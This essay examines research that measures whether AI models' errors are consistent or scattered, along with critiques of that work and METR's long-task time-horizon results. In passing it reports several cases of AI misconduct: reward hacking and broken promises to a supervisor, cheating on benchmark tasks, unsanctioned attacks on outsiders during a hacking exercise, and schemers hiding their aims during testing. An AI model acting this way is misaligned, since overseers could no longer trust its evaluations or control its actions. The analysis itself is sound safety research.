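The survey is also weak evidence because it records only opinions. The participants largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that clever creatures may look less coherent because people find their plans harder to follow. He also acknowledged that something can become more effective while becoming less coherent. Suppose a weak system has 10 units of ability and uses 80 per cent of them consistently, while a strong one has 100 and uses 30 per cent consistently. The strong system still applies 30 units to its goals, and the weak one applies 8.

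### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the target. Variance measures how widely the answers spread around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that varies from one attempt to the next.

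| Model's answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 or −3, equally often | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 or 5, equally often | 3 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |

If the correct answer is 0, always answering 3 is as bad as switching between 3 and −3, but only the first pattern looks like aiming at the wrong target. Hägele and colleagues compare repeated errors to the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, and varying errors to industrial accidents. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry while the reactor melts down.

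For programming tasks, they recorded 1 when the model's code passed a test and 0 when it failed, with 1 as the target. Suppose the code passes a certain test in a share p of attempts. The error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

On a single test, error-incoherence equals the success rate, so a model that passes 90 per cent of the time scores 0.9. For many tests, the researchers divide the total variance by the total error, so tests that the model always fails lower the score. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on probabilities, and two alternative formulas gave similar results.

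The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed software problems from SWE-bench, and described how they would behave in situations that matter for AI safety, such as when someone wants to disconnect them. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question or problem. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they put ten sets of examples in the prompt, one set at a time, and collected three attempts with each, so the variance includes the effect of the prompt as well as chance. They also let the Anthropic and OpenAI models give a probability for every option instead of having to choose one.

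### Longer reasoning and larger models

Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning on all these kinds of task. On SWE-bench, where the researchers measured length in actions instead of words, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less. Some safety questions were open-ended and had no fixed target for measuring bias, so the researchers measured only how much the answers differed in meaning. These differences also generally grew with length. In one of the most extreme multiple-choice cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

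The effect of model size on consistency varied with the difficulty of the question. Hägele and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, using this length as a measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on the easiest questions but less consistent on the hardest, although this last trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent with size on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

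These results do not conflict with the finding that more capable models have fewer circular preferences. A model can rank outcomes consistently and still give a different wrong answer each time someone asks it the same hard chemistry question.

The researchers also studied goal-seeking in a case where the target was certain. They trained small networks, with between about 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical valley. Each network then took 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, and bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. The invented numbers below illustrate how this affects error-incoherence.

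| Relative size of network | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.8 |

The largest network in this example has the highest error-incoherence, even though its variance is only a quarter of the smallest network's, because its bias has shrunk by an even greater proportion. Hägele and colleagues conclude that their networks learned the right target faster than they learned to keep up a long sequence of steps.

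That conclusion fits the measurements, but the set-up was unusual. The networks always gave the prediction with the highest probability, without random sampling, so variance meant only that different starting points led to different end points. They were also trained to copy a program that had the right goal, so the experiment could not show whether a network that learned from rewards would learn a wrong one.

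### Disputes over what the scores mean

According to the forum post, the researchers switch between their technical meaning of "incoherence" and the ordinary one. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has no error-incoherence. A commenter adds that in some games the best players have to randomise. Anyone who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors will soon lose, so a good player varies their moves unpredictably, and the measure would count this variation as incoherence.

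One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, since they had not studied how many errors a model makes or whether its errors within a single attempt fit together. The team changed the term to error-incoherence and toned down the blog post, which had presented the results as evidence against "supercoherence" in larger models. The revised version calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, but the revised paper still suggests that future AI systems are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

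Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's hacking exercise illustrates why consistency within an attempt matters. The model took unsanctioned actions against outsiders in nine of its 43 runs. If those runs count as 1 and the rest as 0, with 0 as the target, its error-incoherence is 1 − 9/43, or about 0.79. In replays from just before the attack, it attacked every time, even with all 16 clarifications, so its error-incoherence was 0. The overreach looks like an occasional accident when measured from the start of the exercise, but like a settled aim when measured from the point of attack.

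Longer reasoning may only be a sign that a question is harder. To check this, Hägele and colleagues compared longer-than-median attempts with shorter ones at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence on both the science questions and SWE-bench, although they were about as successful. Question difficulty therefore cannot explain the whole effect.

But the researchers did not choose which attempts would be long, and a model may reason for longer because it is already confused. One critic pointed out that a long argument may also make more of the available answers seem plausible than a short one, whichever model is answering. When the researchers did influence the length, by giving models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This makes it doubtful that extra reasoning causes inconsistent errors.

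Averaging several answers to the same question also made errors more consistent. With o4-mini, doubling the number of answers roughly halved the variance. Averaging is of limited use to an agent that takes irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, because the agent cannot undo the action to try again and average the results.

Another commenter called the link between length and error-incoherence trivial, because everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks. But more mistakes do not necessarily raise the incoherence score. A mistake that the model makes every time adds to the bias, and on a single programming test, a model that fails more often gets a lower incoherence score. The result is therefore informative, though much more about the pattern of a model's errors than about their cause.

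We also learn little from a high score when a system rarely fails. If we count only wins and losses, a chess program that wins 999 games out of 1,000 has an error-incoherence of 0.999, even though it pursues its goal very steadily. The forum post uses the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 to challenge the idea that high error-incoherence is reassuring. One of the researchers replied that this would be a better position to be in. If such a model pursued something it had not learned to pursue, its copies would be unlikely to pursue the same thing, or to do so for long. That would make a coordinated disaster less likely, but only if the danger comes from the model's errors and not from what it does successfully.

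Consistent errors can also be misleading, because a model that always gets a question wrong for lack of knowledge has high bias but no wrong goal. The smallest networks in the valley experiment, for example, stopped making progress because they could no longer work out the right steps. The forum post objects that their bias came from a lack of ability, so its rapid fall in larger networks gives almost no evidence about whether a very capable AI would be misaligned.

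Hidden aims are even harder to find with this method. A scheming model would have good reason to answer science questions and repair software correctly during testing, so its few mistakes would not reveal its plans. One of the researchers replied that scheming would show up as bias, because a schemer consistently brings about a particular unwanted outcome. But the test would detect that bias only if it included a situation in which the schemer acts on its plan. The revised blog post acknowledges that the method needs a clear target, which limits what it can show about hidden objectives and open-ended goals.

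Faulty rewards are another source of consistent failure. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a part that comes from not doing what training rewarded and a part that comes from rewarding the wrong thing. They believe their tasks involved little of the second. They worry that where rewards are faulty, bias will come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model will more reliably do what earned the reward. One example is the late version of o3, which usually broke its promise to a supervisor if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. Hägele and colleagues conclude that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention, a conclusion many of their critics could accept.

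The researchers also offer a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model is a system whose state changes with every word it produces, and very few of all possible systems of this kind optimise one fixed quantity. The forum post answers that systems that write grammatical English are also extremely rare, yet training produces them. One of the researchers agreed and said that this was the point, because every useful property takes work. The argument gives a reason to think that a steady goal-seeker will not arise by accident, but developers might still produce one if they train models hard on tasks that require steadiness.

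One commenter made a better case for taking the study seriously. If a model became very good at reaching goals but learned a wrong one, it should fail in much the same way whenever it had the chance, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. If a model's errors are mostly scattered, this is some evidence that it has not become good at pursuing a wrong goal. The commenter still thought the evidence "extremely weak" when applied to much more capable systems.

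### What longer tasks add

The researchers ran these experiments in the summer of 2025, and models have since become much better at long tasks. Another critic found the paper's premise ridiculous because the AI industry is competing to build models that stay coherent for longer. The best-known measure of this progress is the 50 per cent time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model has a two-hour horizon if it succeeds about half the time at tasks that take skilled people two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

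METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025 and found a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, although the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to test such models, so it added much longer ones in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

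The growth is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates METR's results with different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Tenfold increases in the horizon may not all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

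Longer horizons do show that models can carry out long tasks. Suppose a single slip ruins a 100-step task. An agent that slips once in 100 steps on average will finish the task 37 per cent of the time, while one that slips once in 1,000 steps will finish it 90 per cent of the time. A model that completes a week's work must either slip very rarely or notice and repair its slips. The competence argument predicts this ability, which means that models now fail less often on tasks of a given length.

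The horizon does not measure how consistent the remaining failures are. As in the valley experiment, a model may complete more tasks while variance makes up a growing share of its error. METR's results for GPT-5 allow a rough estimate of that share. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, the average error was (0 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5 and the average variance was (0 + 0 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.083, so the error-incoherence was only about 0.17.

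This fits poorly with the statement in the revised blog post that variance dominates errors on long tasks. But the estimate is crude, because METR typically runs each task only six times, and a pass-or-fail record treats two different failures as the same. The estimate also doesn't show that GPT-5 was pursuing a wrong goal on the tasks it always failed, since they may have been too hard for it.

Most of METR's tasks also have results that a computer can check. In the November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. At a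 success rate of 80 per cent, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026).

In some of these failures, the model may be working steadily towards a goal it has misunderstood. In June, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions when tested on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. In a more open-ended research task, the model also chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. To learn whether such mistakes are consistent, researchers would have to repeat the same task many times and compare what the model aimed for in each attempt.

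Success on a long task can be ambiguous too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some of METR's tests. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. An agent that completes a long task by cheating may pursue one aim throughout, but that aim could be to pass the test rather than to do the work its users wanted. Even an agent that does the work honestly may drop the goal when the task ends, or drift from it if something in a later task conflicts with it.
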